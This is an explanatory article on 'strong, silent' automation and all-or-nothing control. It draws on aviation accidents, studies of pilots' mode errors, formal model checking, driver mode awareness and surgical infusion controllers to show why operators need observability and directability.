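# Strong, Silent Automation and All-or-Nothing Control

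## What are "strong, silent" automation and modes?

Strong, silent automation is a term from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. It describes automated systems that can act with considerable authority but give their operators little usable information about what the systems are doing or will do next. When such a system does something unexpected, the operator's only practical choices are often to let it continue or to switch it off and do the whole job by hand. An operator has *all-or-nothing control* when the only usable settings are fully automatic and fully manual.

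Operators usually want something between full automation and full manual control. A pilot may be happy with the aircraft's heading and speed but want to change its rate of descent. Whether the pilot can change only that depends on the equipment's design. Most research on this question comes from airline cockpits, where computers took over much of the routine flying during the 1980s.

### Supervising an automated cockpit

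Without automation, a pilot controls an aircraft by continuously moving the flight controls and throttles. In a modern airliner, the pilot spends most of the flight giving instructions to computers, watching the results and stepping in when needed. Engineers call this *supervisory control*. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, follows the engineer Thomas Sheridan in dividing the work into five roles: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Suppose an air traffic controller clears an aircraft to climb. The crew plans which settings will produce the climb, "teaches" the automation by entering them, and monitors the instruments to see that the climb begins. If it doesn't, the crew intervenes and may learn something about the equipment for next time.

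Three pieces of equipment do most of the flying. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold or change heading and altitude. The autothrottle sets engine power, often to hold a chosen speed. The flight management computer stores the planned route as a chain of waypoints, some with altitude or speed restrictions, and can send commands to the autopilot and the autothrottle. Pilots use it through a keypad and a small screen that shows about twelve lines at a time, so most of its contents are on other menu pages. For more immediate changes, they use the mode control panel, a row of knobs, buttons and number windows. A pilot told to fly a heading of 180 degrees turns the heading knob until its window reads 180, then presses the knob to select the heading mode.

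A *mode* is a configuration that determines how a system behaves and how it interprets a given input. In heading mode, the autopilot steers to the heading set in the heading window. In lateral navigation mode, it follows the stored route, and the heading window has no effect on the steering. A route typed into the flight management computer does nothing until a pilot selects the mode that uses it. Sometimes a mode combines settings from the panel and the computer. During a descent in vertical navigation mode, Olson explains, the controlling altitude is the higher of the one set on the panel and a restriction stored in the computer.

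One knob can also set two different things, depending on the mode. In January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg, France, meant to set a descent angle of about three degrees. In Olson's account, the active mode treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway. At an approach speed of 140 knots, a three-degree descent is only about 750 feet per minute. Researchers call this a *mode error*, an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another.

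### Strong, silent and difficult to direct

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots and instructors. They described parts of the cockpit automation as "strong but sometimes silent and difficult to direct when time is short". A system can have one of these properties without the others.

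A *strong* system has the authority to act on its own, sometimes against the operator's inputs. Designers often have good reason to grant this authority, for instance to stop an aircraft from flying dangerously fast or slow. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger when such a system acts on false data. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software could lower the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail. Other automatic functions could move the stabilizer too, but the pilot could stop them by pulling back on the control column, which tripped a switch under the cockpit floor and stopped the motor. Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that the design disabled this switch whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back therefore stopped a nose-down movement from the autopilot but not one from MCAS. A pilot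 who could not tell which of them was moving the stabilizer could not predict whether pulling would help. On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in October 2018 after a faulty sensor reading set MCAS off repeatedly, the crew did not know that the software existed.

*Silent* refers to feedback. The relevant data are usually somewhere in the cockpit, but they are hard to notice at the right moment. On the Boeing 757, for example, selecting a different landing runway also makes the flight management computer delete the altitude restrictions stored for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway would mean a new descent path, often because the aircraft would now land in the opposite direction. But the old restrictions still apply when the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway. Olson reports that pilots often miss the deletion because they check the displays for changes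 they expect, and they do not expect this one.

Pilots' own questions best illustrate what silence means in practice. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The crews were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. Human factors researchers credit Wiener's work with the question "What's it doing now?" and related questions about why the automation is doing that, how it got into this state and what it will do next. More than thirty years later, Barshi and colleagues found that pilots still ask such questions.

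Woods and Sarter added remarks from their own investigations to the list, and some of these describe a different kind of problem. A pilot who asks "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" already knows what the automation is doing. The pilot needs a control to stop it, and a better display will not help much.

A system is *difficult to direct* when its operator cannot easily change its behaviour while it keeps working. Older autopilots are a mild example. When they tracked radio stations on the ground, they rocked the wings enough to make passengers uncomfortable. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, observed that many airline pilots therefore left the feature unused, even on nonstop flights across the United States. They suggested that designers might let users control settings such as the gain, which governs how strongly the autopilot reacts to an error. With such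 a setting, a pilot could have kept the tracking and softened the ride.

Newer cockpits had more settings, but pilots could not always reach the right one in time. Olson cites a survey of pilots of highly automated aircraft in which more than 75 percent of the reported problems with overriding the automation concerned reprogramming it, and the rest concerned taking manual control. The survey counted reported problems, not how often either action fails in ordinary flying, but it suggests that turning the automation off was seldom the difficulty. This is consistent with a remark Woods and Sarter heard from training managers, that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off."

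### Hidden workings, hidden activity and missing controls

People who complain that a machine is opaque may mean that they cannot follow its internal workings, cannot see what it is currently doing, or cannot correct part of what it does. These problems often occur together, but they need different remedies.

Automation can hide its workings without causing harm. Airliners have a yaw damper, a device that suppresses a side-to-side oscillation too quick for most pilots to control by hand. Wiener and Curry describe it as built in and unregulated by the crew. Pilots don't follow its calculations, and in normal flight they don't need to. The moving map that shows an airliner's route is similar. Few pilots could reproduce the arithmetic behind it, but they can see at a glance where the aircraft is and where it will go.

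Woods and Sarter cite that map as a model of *observability*, their term for how little work a person must do to extract meaning from the available data. They separate it from data availability, which means only that a fact appears somewhere on a display. The short text labels that announce the autopilot's modes are available in this sense but have low observability; one pilot told them that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it". In a simulator study that Olson describes, nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed to detect an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Woods and Sarter's demanding test for any display is whether it helps people notice things they were not looking for.

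An operator can have all this and still lack *directability*, the ability to change part of what the automation does without stopping it. Woods and Sarter point out that users who can see into a machine's reasoning might be able to identify what is wrong with its solution but have no way to influence it except manual takeover. This is the central problem of all-or-nothing control. Poor visibility makes it worse. An operator who cannot follow how the automation arrived at a plan may not know which part to change, and one who notices a problem late may have time only for the fastest control within reach, usually the disconnect button. Repairing the displays solves these two problems, but it does not add a control that the designers left out or remove coupling, the dependence between machine functions that makes a change to one disturb others.

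### How the idea developed

Wiener and Curry wrote their 1980 paper for NASA when cheap microprocessors had made it feasible to automate many cockpit tasks. They argued that engineers now had to ask whether they should automate a function, rather than whether they could. They saw that automation turns the operator into a monitor and supervisor, and they asked whether a system about to change its own configuration should make the change and then inform the operator, or wait for the operator's approval. They also asked whether it should give the reason for the change. Their first guideline for control tasks was that operators should find the system easy to interpret. The second was that the system should do the task the way its user wants it done, as far as safety and other constraints allow. The paper contains both halves of the later theory in outline, although Wiener and Curry did not present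 them as a pair.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew mainly on process plants, where operators oversee continuous industrial production from a control room. Bainbridge argued that designers who distrust the operator automate whatever they can, then leave the same operator to do the tasks they could not work out how to automate, watch the machinery, and take over when it fails. Bainbridge also noted that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault, because the controller keeps correcting for the disturbance and the readings look normal until the trend has gone too far to control.

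Another passage in the same paper bears on partial correction. If a computer makes decisions by methods, or at a speed, that the operator cannot follow, an operator who doubts a decision cannot trace the steps back "to see how far he does agree". Bainbridge's wording allows for degrees of agreement. An operator might accept the first four steps of a plan and reject the fifth, but someone who sees only the outcome has to accept or reject the whole plan. Bainbridge recommended that the computer decide in ways and at a pace that people can follow, even if that is less technically efficient.

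By the mid-1990s researchers had records of many incidents involving highly automated aircraft. *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (Billings, 1996) connected many of these incidents, and a few serious accidents, to four attributes of the equipment: complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity. Complexity means more components and calculations than a crew can keep track of. Coupling refers to the connections among components. Autonomy is the capacity to run for long periods with little input, which lengthens the time between an instruction and its effect. For example, before leaving the gate, pilots may enter a waypoint that matters only hours later, when a relief crew is flying. Opacity, which Billings also calls inadequate feedback, means the same thing as silence.

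Billings's four attributes do not include strength, but Olson's later list adds it under the name "authority." According to Olson, designers can correct low observability by applying known human factors principles. They have much less room to limit the effects of complexity, coupling, autonomy and authority, since a system often needs these attributes to do its job. If Olson is right, silence is the easiest of these faults to fix, and operators will still work with strong, tightly coupled machines, though with better displays.

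Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, turned the diagnosis into two requirements that designers should meet from the beginning: observability and directability. Users need to see what the automation is doing and will do next, relative to the state of the process being controlled, and they need to be able to redirect it fluently when they see a reason to intervene. Providing a command for this is not enough if the command takes too long to use. For example, a flight management computer that needs two minutes of typing to accept a correction is of little use to a crew with thirty seconds to act.

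The vocabulary has since spread beyond aviation. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, a 2013 article on military and other robots, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues credited Woods with the phrase "strong silent automation". They thought a machine that doesn't explain its actions is bad enough, but one that can't respond to human direction when something goes wrong is even more frustrating or dangerous. In *When AI agents misbehave*, Woods (2025) applies the same warning to software agents, arguing that the harm from misbehaviour grows with the agents' capabilities and the authority people delegate to them.

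## Why do operators lose track of the mode?

A mode error requires a machine with several modes and a person who has lost track of which one is active. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) therefore treat it as a breakdown of the human-machine system and look for its causes in both the design of the modes and the user's attention.

### How a mode error happens

In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) illustrate the problem with the example of a household remote control that can operate a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box. A viewer presses the "VCR" button, starts a film and puts the remote down. When the telephone rings, the viewer presses "mute", but the sound carries on because the remote is still in VCR mode, where the mute button does nothing. To silence the television, the viewer has to press "TV" first. Nothing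 on the remote shows which device button the viewer pressed last, so the viewer has to remember.

The viewer wanted silence and pressed the button marked for it, but had a mistaken belief about the remote, so pressing buttons more carefully would not have helped. Psychologists had classified such errors as slips, meaning actions that don't match what the person intended. Woods and colleagues find the label awkward because in a mode error the action does seem to match the intention, and the person has misjudged the situation.

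Modes tend to change on a different schedule from a user's other actions, so a choice made an hour ago can determine what an input means now. This makes it easier to lose track of the mode. Each extra mode also gives the user more to learn, and more to keep track of while doing something else.

### The crash near Strasbourg

On the A320 that crashed near Strasbourg, pilots set the descent with a knob whose small display window served two modes. A pushbutton switched between flight path angle mode, in degrees, and vertical speed mode, in feet per minute. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Airbus A320-111*, the window showed only two digits in either mode, so a descent of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". A label near the number identified the mode.

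The captain had briefed a 3.3-degree glide path, which at a ground speed of 145 knots means descending about 850 feet per minute. The aircraft instead descended at about 3,300 feet per minute, a slope of nearly 13 degrees. It hit a mountainside at 2,620 feet about 45 seconds after leaving 5,000 feet. On the intended slope it would have lost only about 640 feet in that time. Eighty-seven of the 96 people on board died.

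The French investigators were less certain about the mode mix-up than Olson, who treats it as settled. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993), they could not establish the reason for the high descent rate with any certainty. They thought it "quite probable" that the crew had either confused the two modes or set the wrong value, perhaps by mechanically dialling in the number from the briefing. They considered a fault in the control unit "very improbable" but did not rule it out. The FAA's summary of their work uses stronger wording than theirs, calling the crew's mode selection error "highly probable".

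According to the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (1993), France's civil aviation authority had warned airlines about confusing the two modes by 20 February 1992, a month after the crash. Later versions of the display show a full "-3300" in vertical speed mode.

The investigators were surer about why nobody stopped the descent than about what caused it. The crew could have noticed a descent rate four times the normal one, a nose-down attitude and a rising airspeed. But a late change of plan had left them with a lot to do at once. Both pilots concentrated on lining up with the runway, left the vertical path to the automation and skipped many of the required cross-checks. The Commission of Investigation also found that the display suited normal situations but gave too little warning to a crew that had made a wrong setting. About 30 seconds into the descent,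 and about 15 seconds before the crash, the captain remarked that they needed to watch it.

The captain had 8,806 flying hours but only 162 on the A320, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). Less than seven weeks before the accident, he had been levelling off in another A320 when its descent rate unexpectedly rose to 5,000 feet per minute. That time he noticed and overrode the autopilot. The airline and the manufacturer investigated the event but could not explain it.

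### When the system changes its own mode

If the Strasbourg crew did confuse the modes, they made the same kind of error as the viewer with the remote, entering something that the machine acted on at once. Early computer programs all worked this way. A word processor does nothing until somebody types, so a mode error can occur only when the user acts. Modern cockpit automation, however, can fly from shortly after takeoff through landing on instructions the crew entered much earlier. A wrong setting may go unnoticed for a long time, and a pilot can now also make an error by failing to intervene when necessary.

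The automation can also change mode without a direct command, which researchers call an *indirect mode change*. Some of these changes are routine, as when an autopilot finishes a climb and switches to holding the altitude the pilot set. Others protect the aircraft, for example when the pilot has asked for a climb so steep that the aircraft would become dangerously slow. The most confusing ones occur when a pilot's input has its usual effect but also changes the mode because of the state the system is in.

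Woods and colleagues trace the crash of another A320, at Bangalore in 1990, partly to a change of this kind. On a normal approach, the autothrottle uses engine power to hold the speed, so the pilot can use pitch, the angle of the aircraft's nose, to follow the glide path. The Bangalore aircraft was in OPEN DESCENT mode, in which the engines idle and the guidance system uses pitch to hold the speed. Without engine power, the aircraft could not keep both its speed and its glide path, and the guidance bars on the display directed the pilot well below the proper path. The crew realised what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to recover.

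Pilots could activate OPEN DESCENT in at least five ways, only two of which involved selecting it. The Bangalore pilot appears to have activated it by setting a lower target altitude. Usually this would not have changed the mode, but the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target and the autopilot had already begun to level off there. In that state, setting a lower altitude activated OPEN DESCENT. Woods and colleagues suggest that the pilot may not have known how close the aircraft was to the old target. A pilot who expected no mode change would have had little reason to check the mode labels after turning the altitude knob.

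Woods and colleagues define *mode awareness* as the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does, which takes more than knowing the name of the current mode. A pilot may need to combine the active mode, the targets, the aircraft's position, earlier instructions and anything the other pilot has entered. The system is predictable to a pilot who has all of this information, but it can seem to act on its own if any of it is missing.

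Woods and Sarter conclude that automation surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediately preceding command, its user has gaps in their understanding of how it works in different situations, and it gives weak feedback about its present and coming behaviour. Bangalore fits all three conditions. The mode engaged as a side effect of another command, the pilot may not have foreseen it, and the main sign of it was a changed label. A surprise can also happen without all three. At Strasbourg the first was absent, because the autopilot was carrying out a command the crew had just given.

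### Gaps in what pilots know

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) tested how well working pilots understood such systems. The experiment also appeared as a journal article in 1994. Of the twenty airline pilots who volunteered, fourteen had flown the Boeing 737-300 on scheduled flights and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training for the aircraft. Each pilot flew a simulated flight of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as both second pilot and air traffic control. During quiet stretches, the researchers asked what the automation would do next, or how the pilot would handle an event there was no time to simulate.

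Fewer than six of the twenty pilots had trouble with routine jobs such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse in less familiar situations. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. On this aircraft, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward to takeoff power and controls them until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. After that, it leaves them in place and the pilot can move them freely. A pilot who pulls the levers back at 40 knots must therefore also disconnect the autothrottle, or it will push them forward again while the pilot is trying to stop.

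Sixteen of the twenty pilots left out that step. When the researchers asked about it directly, three of the sixteen realised what they had missed, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. The other four included the step at once, but one of them thought it was standard procedure and did not know what it was for.

Other answers showed similar gaps. Five pilots could name both main mode labels that appear during the takeoff roll, and only one could predict the full sequence. The researchers also asked how to leave the approach mode once the aircraft was following both radio beams to the runway, as a pilot would have to if a controller suddenly ordered a turn to avoid traffic. Three pilots knew all three ways to do this, and seven knew none. Some suggested pressing the approach button again, which would have had no effect.

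The experiment is strong evidence for the second of the three conditions, gaps in understanding, and shows that pilots can have such gaps while doing their everyday work well. A question about which label comes next tests a pilot's knowledge of the system more than the ability to keep track of it in flight. The results do not mean that 80 percent of airline pilots would mishandle a rejected takeoff. The pilots described what they would do, and some might have reacted differently with the levers moving under their hands. Sarter and Woods had also chosen topics that earlier surveys and training sessions had shown to be difficult.

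Experience helped with some errors. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate the mode that would use the new targets they had entered. Only two of the fourteen experienced pilots did so, once each. But the two groups differed markedly on only three tasks in the whole session. Sarter and Woods link gaps in understanding to weak feedback. A pilot corrects a mistaken idea about the automation by seeing it proved wrong. If the situations that would expose the mistake are rare, and the displays show little of what the system is doing when they occur, the pilot can fly for years without discovering it.

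The 737-300 belonged to an early generation of computerised airliners. The same two researchers then studied the A320, whose automation had more authority and autonomy. They surveyed A320 pilots about automation surprises, published the results in 1997, and followed the survey with an experiment in which pilots flew a complete simulated flight. Sarter and Woods (2000) report in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* that mode errors and surprises still occurred, and that there were more opportunities for pilots to intervene late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. They thought this might be because the A320's systems were more autonomous and more closely coupled.

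### Pilots notice the aircraft first

Crews seldom discover a misunderstanding from the displays. Woods and Sarter found that in most cases the aircraft first did something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have started down or climbing through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then the crew may have little time to correct the problem. Pilots can miss even large changes to a display. In the 737-300 experiment, the researchers cut off the radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway, which made the beam's indicator and the guidance bars disappear from the main flight display. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, although they were looking at that display.

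Reports from ordinary airline flying show the same pattern. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched the reports that US airline crews filed in 2012 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential national database of incidents. They found 234 in which the automatic flight system surprised the crew. In 73 percent of these, the surprise was something the aircraft did, such as turning the wrong way or missing an altitude. In 64 percent, the aircraft's speed or position had already changed substantially before the crew noticed. In 63 percent of the cases where the aircraft strayed from its course, air traffic controllers spotted the problem before the pilots did.

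Only ten crews, about 4 percent, said that a mode change itself had surprised them. Trippe and Mauro sorted the reports by what the crew found surprising, so if a crew missed a mode change and then saw the aircraft miss its altitude, the report would count as an altitude surprise. One would expect a low count if pilots rarely notice mode changes when they happen, so it can't be used to estimate how often indirect mode changes lead to surprises.

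The figures on triggers are harder to explain by indirect mode changes. Trippe and Mauro identified a trigger in 213 of the reports. In 66 percent of these, a pilot had made an error in operating the automation, and in about half of those cases the pilot was trying to comply with an instruction from air traffic control. Many surprises therefore began with a wrong entry that had no visible effect until later. These cases can still meet the first of Woods and Sarter's conditions, because a route change that takes effect ten minutes after the pilot types it also looks like the machine acting on its own. Because crews choose which incidents to report, these percentages don't show how often surprises occur on ordinary flights.

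### Finding mode confusion on paper

Experiments and incident reports catch only the confusions that somebody has already experienced. Engineers can also search a design for them in advance. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes both the machine and the user's understanding of it as state machines, which list the states something can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A program then applies every possible sequence of events to both descriptions and reports any point where they differ. This exhaustive search is called *model checking*, and engineers already use it to find faults in computer hardware.

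Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators of two related airliners, the DC-9 and the MD-88. Everett Palmer of NASA described it in a 1995 paper, "Oops, it didn't arm". A crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet after abandoning an approach, and air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet in the altitude window. This armed the autopilot's *altitude capture*, the function that stops a climb at the selected altitude. At 4,000 feet the captain pressed a button to switch the autopilot from holding a climb rate to holding an airspeed. The capture stayed armed.

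Three seconds later, the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet that the autopilot switched itself to a levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture, which was no longer needed. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. A moment earlier, this would only have made the aircraft climb faster towards 5,000 feet, but now it replaced the levelling-off mode with an ordinary climb. With the capture disarmed, the autopilot would no longer stop the climb at 5,000 feet.

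As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." It had armed, but the captain's own adjustment had cancelled the level-off. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, where it could have conflicted with other traffic on a real flight. The only sign of the danger was that the letters "ALT" disappeared from one small window a tenth of a second before the captain moved the wheel, too late for any pilot to react.

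Rushby reduces this autopilot to two facts: which mode is controlling the climb, and whether the capture is armed. The pilot's assumed model is simpler still. It contains only the belief that once the capture is armed, the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude unless the pilot disarms it. The machine and the pilot agree as long as this holds:

*pilot expects a level-off* = *capture is armed* **or** *levelling-off mode is active*

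The program checks the two sides after every event. It found the following sequence in 0.24 seconds.

| Event | Machine's mode | Capture armed? | Will the machine level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms the capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

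The pilot's model can work without including the levelling-off mode. In the third row, the machine has changed mode, but the pilot's simpler belief is still correct. Trouble comes only with the next input, so a pilot could use this autopilot many times without learning that the belief was wrong.

Palmer and the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson had already analysed the incident by hand and suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby made that change, the program found a new disagreement, in which a pilot who pressed the altitude hold button partway through a climb would disarm the capture without expecting to. Rushby changed the design so that altitude hold suspended the capture instead of disarming it, and the program found another problem. If the levelling-off mode had already begun when the pilot pressed the capture button again to cancel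 it, the aircraft would carry on levelling off. Rushby made the button do nothing in that mode, and the program then reported no more disagreements.

The method's main limit is that somebody has to supply the user's model. In that last repair, Rushby changed the rule for the capture button in both the machine and the pilot's model, so the imaginary pilot knows that the button has stopped working. A real pilot who didn't know this could press the button, expect the climb to continue, and be surprised when the aircraft levelled off.

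Researchers cannot observe pilots' beliefs, which also vary from pilot to pilot, so Rushby proposes building plausible models of them from training materials and the advice of human factors specialists. This is a reasonable way to find faults, since a design that contradicts the training materials deserves attention even if some pilots know better. Finding no faults is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the design agrees with the models tested, and those models leave out most of what happens in a busy cockpit, such as divided attention. Rushby also notes that the example is simplified and may not match the real MD-88 autopilot.

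A user who understands the automation perfectly can still forget which mode it is in. Andre and Degani analysed an incident in which Degani set his car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic on a rainy night. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at 60 for about ten miles, and forgot that the cruise control was engaged. He took his foot off the pedal on an exit ramp, expecting to coast. When the car slowed to just under 40, the cruise control took over and accelerated it towards a busy intersection. He lost control of the car, but the intersection was empty at that moment.

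The car had no indicator that the cruise control was engaged. Its switches looked the same whether the system was on with no speed set, or engaged and set to take over when the driver released the pedal. In the first case the car would keep slowing down, and in the second it would speed up. Even a driver who fully understood the system could not have predicted which would happen without remembering the last few steps. The MD-88 captain's problem was a rule that a reasonable pilot might not know, whereas this driver lacked information that the car did not display. Barshi, Degani and colleagues later applied formal models to the 737 MAX accidents too.

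### Mode awareness in cars

Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, point out that manufacturers now sell cars that combine several levels of automation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. Some Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel while they watch. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver may stop watching until the system asks for help. A driver whose hands are off the wheel may therefore still have to watch the road or may be free to look away, depending on the mode.

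Drawing on earlier driving research, Plum and Shi distinguish between knowing what each mode does and knowing which one is active. Degani on the exit ramp may well have understood how his cruise control worked, but he had forgotten that it was engaged, and better instruction would not have fixed that. A driver who believes that every hands-off mode also permits reading has the opposite problem, and may misuse the system even while looking at a correct mode indicator.

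Their main concern is that researchers often infer mode awareness from behaviour, such as where drivers look or whether they take up another activity. Suppose a driver in a Level 2 car answers a text message. The driver may think the car is in Level 3, or may know that it is in Level 2 and decide that the message is worth the risk. A study that recorded only the texting would count both cases as mode confusion, although a clearer display could help in the first case and would do little in the second. Such a study could also miss real confusion, since a confused driver can do the right thing by chance or because the car's controls happen to encourage it.

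Plum and Shi present an argument about methods, without new experimental results, that affects how much can be concluded from the driving studies. They know of no standard test of mode awareness for drivers, and researchers disagree on whether the term covers only the active mode or every mode the car has. Plum and Shi recommend combining several measures, such as eye movements, driving behaviour and questions about the system, and checking each time whether something other than confusion could explain what the driver did.

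## Why is taking over the only way to correct a silent system?

An operator who notices an automation surprise in time still has to correct it. Often only one part of what the automation is doing is wrong, but the operator ends up replacing all of it. Woods and Sarter trace this to a well-intentioned remedy that designers adopt.

### The right to interrupt

Designers know that their machines will sometimes get things wrong, so they commonly let users interrupt the machine and take over the whole problem whenever they judge that the machine is not handling it well. While the machine is working, the person can only judge its work, and can act on that judgement only by rejecting all of it, so the person is less in charge than it appears. Woods and Sarter conclude that the pair operates in "essentially two modes - fully automatic or fully manual", and compare this to the machine saying "either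 you do it or I'll do it".

Suppose a program has planned an airliner's route around a storm, and the pilot has just heard over the radio that another crew met severe turbulence on one leg. If the pilot lets the program carry on, this information goes unused. That is a serious loss because such programs are brittle, meaning they work well in situations their designers foresaw but can fail badly in others.

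If the pilot rejects the route, they also lose the program's help and have to work out new headings, fuel and arrival times by hand while the storm gets closer. The program could have done the arithmetic for a route the pilot chose, but the design provides no way to ask for that. People tend to reject the machine's work when things are already going badly, so they lose its help when they have the most to do.

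Christoffersen and Woods make the same case in terms of teamwork. They argue that how well a person and a machine handle a difficult problem depends on combining the abilities and information each has. In a two-mode system, only one of them contributes at a time. Christoffersen and Woods also think many such systems perform adequately only because people find ways to cope with machines that are hard to work with. If so, a good safety record is weak evidence that the arrangement is sound, since the operators may be making up for its flaws.

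### What a partial correction requires

To keep the route and change only the rough leg, the pilot must be able to see that leg as a separate item, know what else in the plan depends on it, and have a command that can change it in time.

Suppose the program shows only the next heading. The pilot can tell that the aircraft is going the wrong way, but not which choice in the plan is sending it there, and may try to fix the wrong thing. Pilots did this in a simulator study, described by Olson, of a system that loaded air traffic control instructions directly into the flight management computer and the mode control panel. Pilots who used the system knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice a faulty instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, pilots responded late or to the wrong problem, for instance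 by troubleshooting an autopilot they presumed was broken.

A pilot who can see the leg but not its connections can change it, but can't be sure what else will change. Some Boeing 757 crews selected a parallel runway and unknowingly deleted their altitude restrictions. After an experience like that, a pilot has some reason to leave the plan alone or abandon it rather than make small edits.

Without a suitable command, a pilot who sees the problem and understands its connections can only describe the mistake accurately. Even if a command exists, it may be too slow. Wiener coined the term *clumsy automation* for equipment that saves effort when the operator has little to do and adds effort when the operator is busy. Woods and colleagues explain that this happens so often because the more trouble there is in the aircraft or the patient, the more information people have to take in and pass on.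 Any extra work the computer requires, such as finding the right menu page, therefore tends to come at the worst moment. As a result, an operator can lose the option of a partial correction as the situation gets worse.

Operators can usually still interrupt a silent system because they only have to know that something is wrong and which machine to stop. A pilot, for example, can press the disconnect button without finding the faulty part of the plan, tracing its connections or remembering a menu.

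### Steps between the extremes

An airliner cockpit as a whole offers more than a choice between fully automatic and fully manual control. Woods and colleagues note that the flight management computer gives pilots at least five ways to change altitude, at different levels of automation. They also report that when the pace increased, as it does in crowded airspace near an airport, pilots tended to abandon the flexible but complex modes for simpler, more direct ones. Pilots called this "escaping" from the computer.

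A pilot who switches to heading mode still has an autopilot to fly the chosen heading, but it no longer follows the stored route. The pilot has set the plan aside without correcting it. The two-mode argument therefore holds better for a single function than for the cockpit as a whole. A pilot who wants to fix one leg of a route but has no time to edit it must still choose between following the computer's route and abandoning it.

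Some airlines make this choice before the flight. When Woods and Sarter asked training managers how they dealt with troublesome automation, one answer was "Well, we don't use those features or capabilities." Other managers had handled a problem with a company policy. Rules like these spare crews a difficult decision in the air, but crews lose the feature's benefits.

### Technicians and an expert system

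Some of the evidence for the argument comes from outside aviation. In 1987 Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and David Woods published a study of technicians who used an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge, to look for faults in an electromechanical device. The program directed the diagnosis, and its designers had assigned the technician to gather the data it required.

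The researchers found this division of work inadequate. The technicians met situations the program could not handle, instructions that left out necessary details, and errors they had to recover from. Handling these took substantial knowledge and active participation from the technician, although the technician was supposed to need neither. Woods and colleagues cite the study to support a broader claim that designers often build new technology around textbook cases. A case can differ from the textbook because several parts have failed at once, or merely because somebody carried out a step incorrectly.

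The study mainly shows what is lost while the machine is in charge. A technician whose job is to answer the program's questions has no official way to contribute an idea about the fault. The study provides less evidence about what happens after a person rejects the machine's diagnosis and starts again alone. However, Woods and Sarter say that earlier work in electronic troubleshooting, space operations and aviation had shown that interrupting the machine and taking over is a poor way for people and machines to cooperate.

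### Physicians and infusion controllers

Heart surgery is a more troubling case because the physicians could not rely on the off setting. During an operation, the anaesthesiologist gives the patient powerful drugs that control blood pressure and heart rate. Woods and colleagues describe studies of an automatic controller that regulated the flow of these drugs (Cook and colleagues, 1992; Moll van Charante and colleagues, 1993). The physician entered a target in drops per minute. The device counted the drops as they formed in a small chamber, compared the count with the target and adjusted the flow. One patient might have up to six of these controllers, each for a different drug.

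The controller had three buttons, each with several functions, and a small panel that showed the target rate and messages. If the device could not regulate the flow, it stopped and sounded an alarm, which left the physician to sort out the problem. Alarms were very common. The same fault could produce different messages, depending on an operating mode that the device did not display. After a series of alarms, physicians had great difficulty telling whether the patient had received any of the drug in the meantime. Most alarms came as the patient was being taken off the heart-lung machine, when the physicians were busiest and the controllers were supposed to help most.

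The research began with a series of incidents in which a drug reached the patient while the controller was supposed to be off or halted. The researchers debriefed the people involved and then observed how physicians used the device in surgery. They found that incorrect assembly or a device problem could let the drug flow, sometimes very fast, with little or no visible or audible sign. The physicians saw the patient's condition change but did not identify the controller as the cause, because they believed it was delivering nothing. They treated the changes with other therapies, and none of these patients was harmed.

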